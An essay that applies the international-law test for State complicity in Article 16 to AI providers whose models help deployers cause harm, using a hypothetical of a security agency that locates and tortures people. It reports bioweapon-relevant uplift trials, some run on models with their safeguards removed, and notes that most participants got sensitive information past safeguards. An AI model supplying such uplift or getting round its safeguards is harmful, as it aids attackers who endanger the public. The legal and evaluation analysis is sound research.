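# When Supplying Information Makes an AI Provider Complicit in a Third Party's Harm

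## The question, the parties and the rule for States

Complicity is responsibility for helping another party commit a wrong. The driver of a getaway car, for example, may be prosecuted even though someone else robbed the bank. International law has a similar rule for States. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which a United Nations body of legal experts finished in 2001, a State that knowingly helps another State break international law is responsible for having helped. International lawyers now apply this rule to help that consists only of information. *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law* (Milanovic, 2021) gives the example of a State that shares intelligence with a partner, which then uses it for arguably unlawful drone strikes.

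An AI provider, meaning a company that develops an AI model and makes it available to others, also supplies information. A customer sends the model a request, and the model returns an output, such as text, code, a ranking or a location. If the customer uses that output to hurt someone, the customer has done wrong. It is much less clear whether the provider shares the responsibility. Article 16 is one possible test, but its drafters wrote it for States, so applying it to companies needs justification.

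### Committing a wrong and helping with one

The principal is the party that commits the wrongful act, and the accomplice is a party that helps and is responsible for that help. Under the general rule of international law, each State is responsible only for its own conduct, as a principal. The commentary to the Articles, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), calls this the principle of independent responsibility and treats helping as an exception to it.

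They also distinguish assistance from related conduct. A State that directs and controls another State's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself, while a State that only assists is responsible for its assistance. Incitement without concrete support generally does not count as assistance. A State can also commit a wrong connected with someone else's act without being an accomplice. In the *Corfu Channel* case, a third State had laid mines in Albanian waters, and Albania failed to warn the United Kingdom about them. Albania was responsible for its own failure to warn, whether or not the mine-laying was lawful.

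A company that sells AI can do wrong directly or by helping someone else do wrong. It does wrong directly if it leaks its users' personal data. If a customer uses its model to find a person and beat them, any wrong by the company would be in helping the customer.

That "if" is hard to resolve when the help is information. Someone can use the same address to send an ambulance or to kidnap the person who lives there, and the supplier can't tell which from the address alone. A supplier can infer a good deal about the likely use of a nerve agent from the agent itself, but with a location or a ranked list of names, almost everything depends on what the recipient does next and what the supplier knew about it.

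AI providers face a difficulty that intelligence services mostly do not. An intelligence officer chooses which file to hand over, whereas a provider sells a general capability, and normally no employee looks at an output before the customer receives it. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* explains that the European Union's AI Act defines general-purpose models partly by their ability to do many different tasks competently. The same model may therefore be used to summarise a company's invoices and to rank suspects.

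Milanovic describes designing any complicity rule as a search for a fair balance, because a very narrow rule permits too much harmful cooperation and a very broad one discourages cooperation that does good. On this account, the balance depends mainly on how closely the help must connect to the wrong, how culpable the accomplice must be, and whether the law blames the accomplice as much as the principal. A rule can be strict on one of these and lenient on another, so the question of whether AI providers should be liable for misuse is too general to have one answer.

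### From provider to victim

In the simplest case, a provider supplies a model to a deployer, a company or public body that uses it in its own product or operations, and that use injures a victim. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies the parties using the AI Act's definitions. In the study, a provider develops a system and markets it under its own name, a deployer uses the system "under its authority", and an upstream provider supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred.

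Real supply chains are often longer, which makes the labels harder to apply. Suppose a software firm builds a provider's model into a product and sells the product to a police force. Under the Act's definitions, the firm would be the provider of the finished system, the police force its deployer and the model's developer an upstream provider. For questions of complicity, it is easier to keep calling the model's developer the provider and to call the firm that builds the model into a product the deployer. The police force is the principal if it commits the wrong.

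Under the AI Act, a deployer also takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system, which carries heavier obligations, if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. The same happens if it makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose. The first provider must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. These rules determine who must do the compliance work, but not who is responsible when a customer deliberately hurts people. A company that has handed over its regulatory duties can still have helped the customer cause that harm.

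What a provider can see and stop depends heavily on how customers access its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of access, from a chatbot application to full release of a model's weights, data and code. Three forms of access matter most for complicity.

With a hosted service, the model runs on computers that the provider controls or rents, and customers reach it through an application or a programming interface (API). According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the host can monitor usage, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model.

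When an AI system is installed on the customer's own systems, the provider delivers a copy to a customer it knows, usually under a contract. The provider can bargain for audits or for a right to end the licence. But the requests and outputs stay on the customer's machines, and the provider sees them only if the customer or the contract allows it.

With downloadable weights, the provider publishes the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can run them. The provider has none of the host's listed controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that the developer cannot retract the model either. Developers can still learn indirectly that a type of misuse is occurring, for example from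 abuse of comparable hosted systems or from modified versions that people post publicly, but these signals will seldom identify the user. Knowing about the misuse but not who is responsible is an unusual kind of knowledge for a complicity rule to deal with.

### The Articles on State Responsibility

The International Law Commission wrote the Articles. The United Nations General Assembly set up the Commission, a body of independent experts, to codify and develop international law. James Crawford recounts in the *Introduction* to an edition of the Articles that the Commission put State responsibility on its list of topics in 1949 and began work in 1956, with a focus on injuries to foreigners. That approach stalled, and from 1963 Roberto Ago, then the Special Rapporteur (the member who leads the drafting), turned the project towards general rules that would apply whatever obligation a State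 had broken. The Commission adopted a first full draft in 1996 and the final text in 2001, with Crawford as the last Special Rapporteur.

Because of Ago's turn, the Articles set out when a State is responsible for breaching an obligation it already has under a treaty or another source of law, rather than listing forbidden acts. Article 16 therefore applies only once another rule has made the principal's act unlawful. Ago first called this kind of help "complicity", but dropped the word after criticism from States and some members of the Commission. Moynihan (2016) writes in *Aiding and Assisting*, a paper for the policy institute Chatham House, that the word is still not a term of art in international law. It is convenient, though, and most of the literature uses it.

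The Articles are not a treaty. In December 2001 the General Assembly took note of them and commended them to governments, and it has repeated the commendation several times since. States still disagree about whether to negotiate a convention. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* summarises the autumn 2025 debate, in which several delegations wanted to do so, while others feared that negotiation would unsettle a carefully balanced text. The Assembly's latest resolution on the subject, listed as 80/159 on the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* page, dates from 15 December 2025. The Assembly will return to the question in 2028.

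Because the Articles are not a treaty, they bind States only so far as they reflect customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of what States consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. For Article 16, the best authority is the International Court of Justice's 2007 judgment on the genocide at Srebrenica, in which the Court described the article as "reflecting a customary rule". The Court said the article did not directly apply to the case, because it concerns help from one State to another and the killers at Srebrenica were Bosnian Serb forces. But it used the article's concept of aid or assistance to interpret "complicity" in the Genocide Convention, even though the principal was not a State and only the alleged accomplice was.

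The rest of the support is thinner. Milanovic finds that no State has formally opposed Article 16 since 2001, but also that the practice behind it is "hardly constant and uniform". The US Mission to the UN took the view in its *Statement at the 80th General Assembly Sixth Committee* (2025) that certain articles go beyond existing custom. In *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2025), a statement to the same committee, the United Kingdom acknowledged that States still differ on how far the Articles reflect custom. Neither singled out Article 16. It seems fair to treat Article 16 as law for States, though much of its detail is unsettled.

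One reason for the lack of detail is that few cases reach judgment. The International Court of Justice will not decide a claim if doing so first requires ruling on the conduct of a State that is absent and has not consented. A claim against an accomplice often requires such a ruling, because there is no complicity unless the principal did wrong. Disputes over jurisdiction continue. In September 2026, Germany asked the Court to dismiss Nicaragua's claim that Germany had facilitated genocide in Gaza, as AFP reported in *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026).

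### The three conditions of Article 16

Article 16 applies to a State that "aids or assists" another State in committing a breach of international law. The assisting State is responsible for doing so if it acts "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act", and if the act "would be internationally wrongful if committed by that State". Lawyers divide this rule into conditions in slightly different ways. Moynihan counts four because she separates the existence of help from its link to the wrong, but there are three if those two are combined.

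The first is contribution. The principal must commit the wrongful act, and the help must have contributed significantly to it but need not have been essential. The form of the help hardly matters. Moynihan's examples include weapons, money, airbases and intelligence that locates people for attack or arrest. Moral support is not enough, and on the traditional view a mere failure to act is not enough either.

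The second condition is knowledge of the circumstances, which means the State must know the facts that make the assisted act wrongful. A State that does not know how the recipient intends to use its aid is not responsible under Article 16. The Commission's commentary adds that the State must have meant to facilitate the wrong. The article does not mention this requirement, and lawyers have argued ever since about how to reconcile the commentary with the article.

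The third condition is a matching obligation, meaning that the act would also have been wrongful if the accomplice had committed it. The two States' obligations must have the same content but can come from different sources. Milanovic notes that if two States have joined different treaties that both prohibit inhuman treatment, either State can be complicit in inhuman treatment by the other.

The Commission's commentary in the United Nations collection gives two reasons for keeping the rule this narrow. First, a treaty cannot bind a State that never agreed to it, and a rule on complicity must not impose the treaty's obligations indirectly. Second, States give each other many kinds of aid through many agencies, and a donor should not have to bear the risk that the recipient will divert the aid to an unlawful purpose. A company with thousands of customers could make a similar argument about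 diversion, but the reason about treaties is harder to apply to companies.

None of this binds a company, because the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments* deal only with States and expressly leave aside the responsibility of other entities. Under Article 8, a State is responsible for what private persons do on its instructions or under its direction or control (International Law Commission, 2001), but the article does not give a company any responsibility of its own. No court could hold an AI provider liable under Article 16 as it stands. Applying it to providers means arguing by analogy, and the analogy could hold for one of the article's conditions and fail for another.

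### A provider, a deployer and a security agency

A hypothetical case makes the conditions easier to test. Provider P develops a general-purpose model and offers it as a hosted service. Deployer D, a software company, is one of P's customers and sells a program to a State's security agency. The program ranks people by how much they should interest the agency and estimates each person's location. The agency uses the results to detain people, and it tortures some of them.

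The agency is the principal, and its act is undoubtedly wrongful because it is torture. P has no contract with the agency. Any help from P reaches the torturers through D, which may itself be an accomplice. Because the service is hosted, P can cut D off at any time.

The case has four variants, which differ in what P's model does and in what P has learned:

- Office work. D's staff use the model to draft emails and summarise contracts. The program that ranks and locates people runs on other software.
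- Location. D builds the model into the program, and the model's outputs tell the agency where to find people. P supplies D with the same service as any other customer and has received no report of torture.
- Adaptation. D uses the model as in the location variant, but P's engineers have also adapted it to the task of ranking and locating people. P has still received no report of torture.
- Reports. D uses P's standard service to locate people, and P has adapted nothing. Credible reports then reach P that the agency tortures people it finds with D's program, and P continues the service.

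## How much help counts as a contribution

Article 16 does not define how much help makes a State an accomplice. Under the commentary in the United Nations collection, the help must have "contributed significantly" to the wrongful act but need not have been essential to it. So an accomplice has no defence merely because the principal could have managed alone. Lawyers disagree about how large the contribution has to be.

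### Significant, substantial or material

Milanovic finds that the most common words for the required link are "significantly", "substantially" and "materially", and doesn't try to distinguish them because the answer will depend on the facts. Moynihan traces the history of these terms. The Special Rapporteurs spoke of "material facilitation", and in 1978 the Commission explained that the help had to make the wrong "materially easier" to commit. The Commission later avoided the word, apparently because it could be confused with "material breach", a term from the law of treaties. It is unclear whether the Commission meant "significantly" to be equivalent to "materially" or stricter. Crawford later used the phrase "substantial involvement", which Moynihan takes to be a higher standard.

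In one passage of the commentary, the Commission seems to set a much lower threshold, writing that assistance may have contributed "only to a minor degree". Moynihan considers this inconsistent and prefers "significantly", partly because the Commission used that word again in 2011 in a parallel rule on international organisations. The passage also appears in a paragraph on what an accomplice owes the victim, so the Commission may not have meant it as a test of who is an accomplice.

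Moynihan imagines a State that lets another State's aircraft refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack. The attackers would find it much harder to reach their target without the stop, so the host has contributed significantly. Remote, indirect or minimal help is not enough.

### When one piece of information is enough

Milanovic gives three examples in which State A passes information about a man, X, to State B, which tortures him. In one, A reveals that X has an irrational fear of insects, and B's interrogators shut him in a cramped box with insects. A has contributed, because the torture would not have taken that form without the information. A has also contributed if it supplies details of X's family, which B uses to threaten him, or his whereabouts, which allow B to detain him.

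Without knowing X's whereabouts, B might never have held him, but without knowing about the phobia, B would probably have tortured him by some other method. Information about the phobia therefore made a difference only if we describe the wrong as this particular torture, rather than more broadly as the torture of X. Milanovic's conclusion depends on the narrower description, so help can count because it shaped how the principal committed the wrong.

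That reasoning needs a limit, since almost any help changes something about an act. A bus driver who gets the interrogators to work ten minutes early changes when the torture starts, but hardly anyone would call the driver an accomplice. The help has to change something that matters to the wrong, as the prisoner's terror plainly does.

The same test covers software. In the 2023 conference paper *Complicity in Unlawful Offensive Cyber Operations Under International Law on State Responsibility*, Haataja counts lines of code, malware and information about software vulnerabilities as possible aid, even if the help looks minor to an engineer. Whether such aid contributes significantly depends on what else went into the operation. Information about one unknown vulnerability may be important in building the malware for an attack, but it may be only incidental if the malware exploits several vulnerabilities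 or the attackers combine many tools.

Help can also be so important that the helper counts as a joint perpetrator. Haataja cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to the international law of cyber operations, whose experts take the view that a State supplying "uniquely effective and indispensable decryption capabilities" for another State's attack conducts the operation jointly with it. *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott 2018) reports that one participant in an expert meeting took a narrower view, under which a State is a joint perpetrator only if its own organs or agents carry out the wrongful conduct. The narrower view fits an AI provider better, because the provider's staff do not torture anyone, even if an agency could not find its victims without the provider's model.

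Milanovic's examples of assistance consist only of words, and they presumably count because they give the torturer something usable that he did not have. A possible objection is that much of a model's output is advice, and Haataja cites Crawford for the point that a State does not assist another merely by offering "advice, encouragement or incitement". But a model that gave an agency a list of dissidents' addresses would be helping it, whereas one that only told the agency it ought to pursue them would be giving advice in the excluded sense.

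### Failing to act

Milanovic links the traditional view that omissions don't count as complicity to the International Court of Justice's judgment on Srebrenica, which distinguished complicity from a failure to prevent genocide. Complicity breaches a prohibition on helping. A State that stands by may still be responsible, but only if another rule required it to act, such as the duty to prevent genocide or the duty at issue in *Corfu Channel*.

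Moynihan lists Miles Jackson, Helmut Aust and Vladyslav Lanovoy as scholars who question excluding omissions, and notes that Vaughan Lowe gives a State's failure to apply mandatory sanctions as an example of aid. Including omissions is appealing because a night guard who deliberately leaves the gate unlocked helps the burglars as much as one who hands them a key.

It is hard to decide whose inaction counts as aid. Every State fails to prevent many wrongs that it could have made harder to commit, and it would be absurd to treat all of those failures as aid. An omission can sensibly count only where the State had a duty to act. But breaching that duty is already a ground for holding the State responsible, so calling it complicit as well may be deserved but mainly adds a label.

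The exclusion matters less for a hosted AI service, because each answer is a new act of supply. A provider that learns of abuse and carries on as before is still supplying help. It also gains little by describing its fault as a missing filter or a failure to check the customer's identity, because the help consists of the outputs, and these failures only explain why the provider supplied them.

With downloadable weights, by contrast, the provider acts when it publishes them, and any later failure to warn people or to publish a safer version is an omission. A system installed on the customer's own machines is an intermediate case, because sending an update or renewing the licence is an act but leaving an old copy alone is not. Awkwardly, the provider with the least control after release also does the least afterwards that could count as help. The original publication can still be a contribution,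 but the provider may have known little at the time.

### Help that frees the recipient's own resources

Some aid supports a wrong only indirectly, by freeing other resources for it. Moynihan supposes that a State gives another State ten jeeps for its traffic police. The gift frees ten of the recipient's other jeeps, which its forces use to abuse the rights of a rebel group elsewhere in the country. Moynihan doubts that the donor has contributed significantly, and Milanovic thinks it probably has not. If such aid counted, hardly any State could lawfully help another build up its police or courts, since few recipients have a clean record.

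Aid given for a general purpose can still go directly into a wrong. In the Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice had little doubt that the killers used, at least in part, resources they had because of Belgrade's general policy of support. The court found Serbia not complicit in genocide because it was not proved that Serbia knew enough about the killers' plans. Contribution depends on where the aid ended up. If the donated jeeps had carried the forces that attacked the rebels, it would make little difference that the donor had intended them for traffic duty.

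Moynihan adds that if the donor knows the recipient will divert resources to an illegal purpose, this in itself suggests a link between the aid and the wrong. This makes more sense as a point about evidence than about causation, since the donor's knowledge doesn't change what the aid does. If the recipient's plan was known in advance to rely on the gift, the gift probably mattered to the plan.

General-purpose models constantly free up resources. Suppose a model saves an agency's clerks a thousand hours of paperwork, and the agency moves some of them to interrogations. The reasoning about the jeeps implies that the provider has not contributed significantly to what happens in those interrogations. A rule that counted such savings would make the supplier of almost any useful office software an accomplice.

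### Outputs, capabilities and adapted products

Access to a model that can do thousands of things resembles the gift of jeeps, because its connection with any particular wrong depends on how it is later used. An output stating that a certain man is at a certain address is much closer to Milanovic's example of whereabouts. So the question is whether the principal used an output containing information that was important to the wrong.

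A ranking's contribution is harder to judge than a location's. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 people and an agency detains the top 50. The agency may already have been watching one of them and would have detained her anyway. Another may be someone the agency had never heard of, who ranked twelfth because of a coincidence in his phone records. The ranking contributed far more to his detention than to hers. A model's contribution can therefore be clearest when the model is wrong, because the agency had no other reason to choose that person.

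A model can also contribute by writing software that someone else uses to do harm. Haataja's reasoning about code applies directly to this case. If programmers use a model to write the part of a program that estimates where people are, its output becomes part of the tool. Its output is also part of the tool if they use it to tidy up the login screen, but that contribution is incidental.

A standard product can also contribute significantly to a harm, just as the refuelling base can contribute to the attack even if its host didn't build it with that attack in mind. However, one international criminal tribunal for a time required help to be "specifically directed" to the crime. Adapting a product matters because it usually increases the help. Engineers who connect a model to phone records, test it on past searches and correct its mistakes will make it better at finding people. Their work is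 itself assistance, in addition to the model's outputs. It also makes the provider harder to replace, since a rival's standard model may not do the same job.

### What uplift trials measure

The most direct evidence of how much a model helps comes from uplift trials, which measure how much more people can do with a model than without it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups is probably due to the model.

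Two groups of researchers published studies in February 2026 on whether models help untrained people with biology that could be misused, and their results look very different. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five laboratory tasks that model the work of producing a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

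Only four of the 77 participants with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with models did better on most of the separate tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a reduction) to 2.62. Participants with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

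Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on difficult computer-based biology problems. Ten participants from outside the sciences alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked under only one of these conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts working without models on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

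Both studies used models from roughly the same period, so the gap is most likely due to the type of work. A good answer doesn't give someone the manual skill that comes from practice. The computer-based result may be the better guide for harm that mostly requires information, such as finding a person, though neither study measured anything of that kind.

The laboratory result is also quickly becoming outdated. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's risk findings, notes that Anthropic already treats several Claude models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. That judgment is much stronger than the completion rates from mid-2025 could support.

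A claim of complicity concerns one act, but a trial measures an average over many people. If the estimate of 1.4 is right, and models never cause anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded, then for every 100 successes without models there would be about 140 with them, and 40 of those 140 (29%) would depend on the model. A person who succeeded with a model would therefore probably have succeeded without it. That would defeat a claim if the law required the help to have been essential, but Article 16 doesn't require that. A record of the user's exchanges could also show that the model solved a problem on which the user was stuck. Conversely, a large average gain doesn't prove that a particular offender used any of the model's output.

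Trials may also test something other than the product on sale. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so their trial measured what the models could do rather than what an ordinary customer would have received. But safeguards don't always hinder users much. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists further problems, such as participants in the comparison group who secretly use a model and providers who update a model halfway through a trial. It recommends treating a single study as evidence about one combination of model, task and users.

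Such trials have also been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude whose safeguards had been removed.

### Fifty people or five

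Researchers disagree about what a model's help should be compared with. Anthropic has argued for measuring a model's usefulness against the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, OpenAI has used "uplift" for changes in performance from one model version to the next. Some trials with human participants also compare models. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people planning a virology task with that model made an average of 4.3 critical errors, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison shows how much better the newer model is, but not how much either model helps beyond what the internet already provides.

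The measured contribution of P's model depends heavily on whether it is compared with no model or with a rival's. Suppose, as an invented example, that the security agency in the running case is looking for 100 people. It would find 10 with no model, 55 with a rival's model and 60 with P's. If the 60 include the same 10 people it would have found anyway, then the other 50, or 83% of the 60, were found only because the agency had a model of some kind. P could reply that its own model accounts for just five of the 60, or 8%, because the rival's would have found 55.

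The figure of five is a net difference, though, and the two models might find different people. The lists of 60 and 55 add up to 115 names, but the agency is looking for only 100 people, so at least 15 must appear on both. That leaves up to 45 people whom P's model finds and the rival's would miss. For each of them, the choice of model could decide whether the agency finds them. A provider that cites the small net difference is describing the agency's overall success rate, while a victim will care about whether the rival's model would have found them too.

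Both comparisons are worth making. A government that wants to know whether withdrawing P's model would protect people should consider the rival, because the agency may switch to it. Whether P helped depends on what the agency did with the model it had.

### "Someone else would have supplied it"

P's best argument about the rival is that withdrawing would do little except lose P a customer. The agency would buy the other model, and nearly as many people would be found and tortured. On this argument, a company should not be held responsible for something it could hardly have prevented.

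According to the Commission's commentary, help need not be essential, so P's help still counts even if another provider could have given it. A getaway driver can't escape responsibility by naming other people who would have taken the job. If P could excuse itself by pointing to a rival, the rival could excuse itself by pointing to P, and neither would be responsible, even though the agency finds far more people with either model than with none. The excuse also depends on the rival agreeing to the sale and continuing the service, and it might have refused.

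At the workshop that Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott describe, someone suggested that an essential contribution might make a helper a joint perpetrator. Others asked about information that only speeds up an act that would have happened anyway, and several participants found the test problematic. Speed can matter a great deal, because if the agency finds a man tonight instead of in a year, he loses a year in which he might have left the country.

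Information that the principal could get from a substitute source is different from information the principal already has. If an agency holds a man's correct address and a model repeats it, the model has added little or nothing, and its contribution is doubtful. Information that is public but scattered is a harder case. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the comparison group had access to the whole internet and still did much worse. A model that gathers public facts into a usable answer can make a wrong materially easier to commit, even if each fact was available elsewhere.

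Substitutes matter more for compensation. The Commission wrote that if the wrongful act "would clearly have occurred in any event", the assisting State does not have to compensate for the act itself. That helps P with the 10 people whom the agency would have found without any model, if the agency would also have tortured them. For the others, P would have to show that the agency would have obtained the rival's model and found the same person with it, and the word "clearly" suggests that a plausible guess is not enough. The commentary also leaves open whether one accomplice may rely on the help that another would have given. Even if P succeeds, this only reduces what it owes, and how to divide compensation is a separate problem.

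Providers face a version of the same argument when they decide which requests a model should answer. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes how much the model's help adds beyond what is freely available among the factors to weigh, along with others such as the probability and severity of harm. Anthropic also wants Claude to be more cautious about harm it causes directly than about harm that occurs through someone else's free choice. It considers a locksmith who breaks into a house more to blame than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a student who later breaks into a house.

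These rules are compatible with Article 16 but serve a different purpose. Anthropic is deciding in advance how a model should respond to a request that might come from anyone. It makes sense to consider whether the information is available elsewhere, since a refusal may inconvenience many honest people and stop nobody. Article 16 applies after a particular principal has used particular help. The principal's free choice can't be a defence for the accomplice then, because complicity nearly always involves someone else's free choice. But it is a reason to hold the accomplice responsible for the help rather than for the whole wrong, as the comparison of the locksmiths also roughly suggests.

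### The contribution in each variant

In the office-work variant, P has not contributed significantly, because other software ranks and locates people. P's help may leave D's staff more time to improve that software, but this is like the jeeps case, with D standing between P and the agency. P's contribution would be significant if D's programmers had used the model to write the core of the locating program.

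In the location variant, P has contributed significantly to the torture of the people the agency found using the model's outputs. Like the whereabouts in Milanovic's example, each output lets the agency detain someone it goes on to torture. D's role as intermediary makes little difference, because D's program passes on the useful information. P hasn't contributed to the torture of a prisoner the agency found through a neighbour's tip-off. P's contribution also wouldn't be significant if D's own software had worked out the locations and the model had only put them into readable sentences.

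Adapting the model makes P's contribution larger and easier to prove. P's engineers have improved the model at the task that leads the agency to its victims, and a rival's standard service may be a poor replacement. But P had already contributed enough in the location variant, so this condition would be met without the engineers' work.

The reports of torture give P reason to know what happens to the people its model finds, but they do not increase P's contribution. The model locates people exactly as it did before, and P's reading the reports does not help the agency find more of them. P's decision to continue is still more than a mere omission, because its computers keep supplying D with new locations.

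## What an accomplice must know

In the running case, the reports of torture add nothing to P's contribution, but whether P is an accomplice may still depend on them, because Article 16 also requires knowledge of the circumstances. Lawyers disagree more about this requirement than about any other part of the rule.

### The article and its commentary

On a plain reading, the text makes a State responsible if it sells weapons knowing that the buyer will use them for war crimes, whatever the State hopes will happen. But the International Law Commission's commentary adds that the State must give its help "with a view to facilitating" the wrong. A seller that wants only the money could argue that it had no such aim.

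The commentary isn't consistent either. Milanovic finds "with a view to" in it three times, "deliberately" three times and some form of "intent" twice, but its opening paragraph gives the example of a State "knowingly" providing an essential facility. In a passage on human rights abuses, the Commission seems to require both awareness and intent. It never defined intent, and its members came from different legal systems. German courts treat a result as intended if someone foresaw it as possible and accepted it, but an English lawyer would probably call that recklessness.

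Article 41 forbids States to help maintain a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no State may depart, such as the ban on torture. The article does not mention knowledge, because the Commission thought it "hardly conceivable" that a State would not have notice of such a breach. As Milanovic points out, this explanation suggests that the Commission understood fault under Article 16 to depend on what the State knew rather than what it wanted.

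### The case for knowledge and the case for intent

Vaughan Lowe, Miles Jackson and Vladyslav Lanovoy are among the scholars who think knowledge is enough. In Milanovic's summary, their side finds it unacceptable that an arms seller could escape responsibility merely because it didn't want the war crimes it knew would follow. They would give the text priority over the commentary, which the Commission examines less closely during drafting. They also rely on international criminal law, in which the Nuremberg military tribunals and the later tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted accomplices who knew their acts would assist a crime. It would be odd if an official went to prison for helping with a crime while the State that employed him had no responsibility.

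Helmut Aust and James Crawford favour requiring intent. Those who take this view read the text of Article 16 together with its commentary and doubt that States would accept anything broader. States often help partners with poor records, for example against terrorism, and a knowledge test might discourage useful cooperation. They also distinguish criminal law, which protects a small set of especially important interests, from Article 16, which covers every international obligation, including those in trade agreements.

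The statute of the International Criminal Court weakens the criminal law argument for a knowledge test, because it requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The argument from State practice for an intent test also has a gap. A State can know that its partner has a bad record without knowing that the partner will use this particular help to commit a wrong, so much of the cooperation that supporters of an intent test want to protect would also be lawful under a knowledge test.

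The best reply to those who would require intent comes from the negotiations on the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty. The United States proposed a ban on transfers made for the purpose of facilitating international crimes. According to Milanovic, Mexico objected that no government would admit to such a purpose even internally, so the ban would have no practical effect. The negotiators replaced the purpose test with a knowledge test. Defenders of intent can answer that States accepted the broader test because the treaty deals with weapons and the gravest crimes, so their choice is weak evidence about a rule covering every treaty.

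Most States have not said which standard they favour, but Germany has. In *Lack of plausibility*, a pleading for Germany before the International Court of Justice, Peters (2024) argued that complicity requires both knowledge and an intention to facilitate the wrong. She cited Germany's repeated appeals to Israel to respect international law as evidence that Germany did not intend to facilitate Israel's alleged violations in Gaza. Such appeals would be a good defence if the law required purpose, but a poor one if knowledge were enough, since protesting about an abuse may show that a State knew of it.

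### Direct and indirect intent

Milanovic thinks the two sides are arguing over a false choice, because in law "intent" covers more than purpose. A person has direct intent if they act in order to bring about a result, and indirect intent if they don't want the result but are practically certain it will follow. In his example, a man blows up a train to kill one passenger, knowing that the others will die too. Their deaths don't serve his purpose, but in many legal systems he would count as having intended them.

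Applying this to Article 16, he argues that nobody can be sure what another person will do, because people change their minds. If the article is to cover future wrongs, knowing about them can therefore only mean being practically certain. The assisting State must be practically certain both that the recipient is committing or will commit the wrong and that it will use the help to do so. A State that is practically certain of both and still helps has accepted that it will facilitate the wrong. This is indirect intent, which satisfies both the article's text and its commentary.

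A State that acts with direct intent doesn't need to be certain that the harm will happen. Similarly, an untrained man who shoots at someone 500 metres away, intending to kill him, commits murder if he succeeds, even if he expected to miss. Milanovic imagines a State that opens its airspace to an ally to support an invasion the ally is considering. If the ally invades through that airspace, the State is responsible, even if it thought the threatened country would probably give in first.

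Indirect intent is almost the same as knowledge. Milanovic says the difference is that it requires practical certainty about how the recipient will use the help, as well as knowledge of the circumstances. A State that knows its partner tortures prisoners, but doubts that its own information will play any part, knows the circumstances without intending to facilitate the torture. Otherwise, the test gives supporters of a knowledge standard nearly everything they wanted, and anyone who thinks intent means purpose will object that it counts as a test of intent only because of how intent is defined.

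In experiments by Joshua Knobe that Milanovic describes, people read about someone who causes a harmful side effect while pursuing another goal. Given only two options, most said that the person caused the harm intentionally. But when other researchers offered more options, people most often chose "knowingly". Perhaps people blame someone who knowingly causes harm without believing that the person meant to cause it. That would support holding a knowing accomplice responsible, but not the claim that the accomplice "intended" to help.

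Milanovic presents his reading as a proposal, since State practice is too thin to prove it. He also admits that nobody can say exactly where practical certainty begins. If being 95% sure counts as knowledge, it isn't obvious why being 90% or 75% sure should not. He expects the gravity of the wrong to influence courts.

### Wilful blindness

A State could try to escape this rule by making sure it never finds out. English courts developed the doctrine of wilful blindness to deal with people who do this, and American courts adopted it. But Milanovic shows that courts have used the phrase to mean quite different things.

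The term "constructive knowledge" sometimes only describes how a court proves actual knowledge. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines because it kept a close watch on its waters. This ordinary inference from evidence needs no special doctrine.

Other courts have applied the phrase to people who suspected something and carelessly failed to check. André Nollkaemper and colleagues have proposed a similar standard for States, which would require only that a State should have known. The Commission considered that standard when drafting Article 16 but did not adopt it. Milanovic opposes it because it would require States to investigate before almost any kind of cooperation. Investigation may not help much, since even a careful State often can't be certain what its partner will do.

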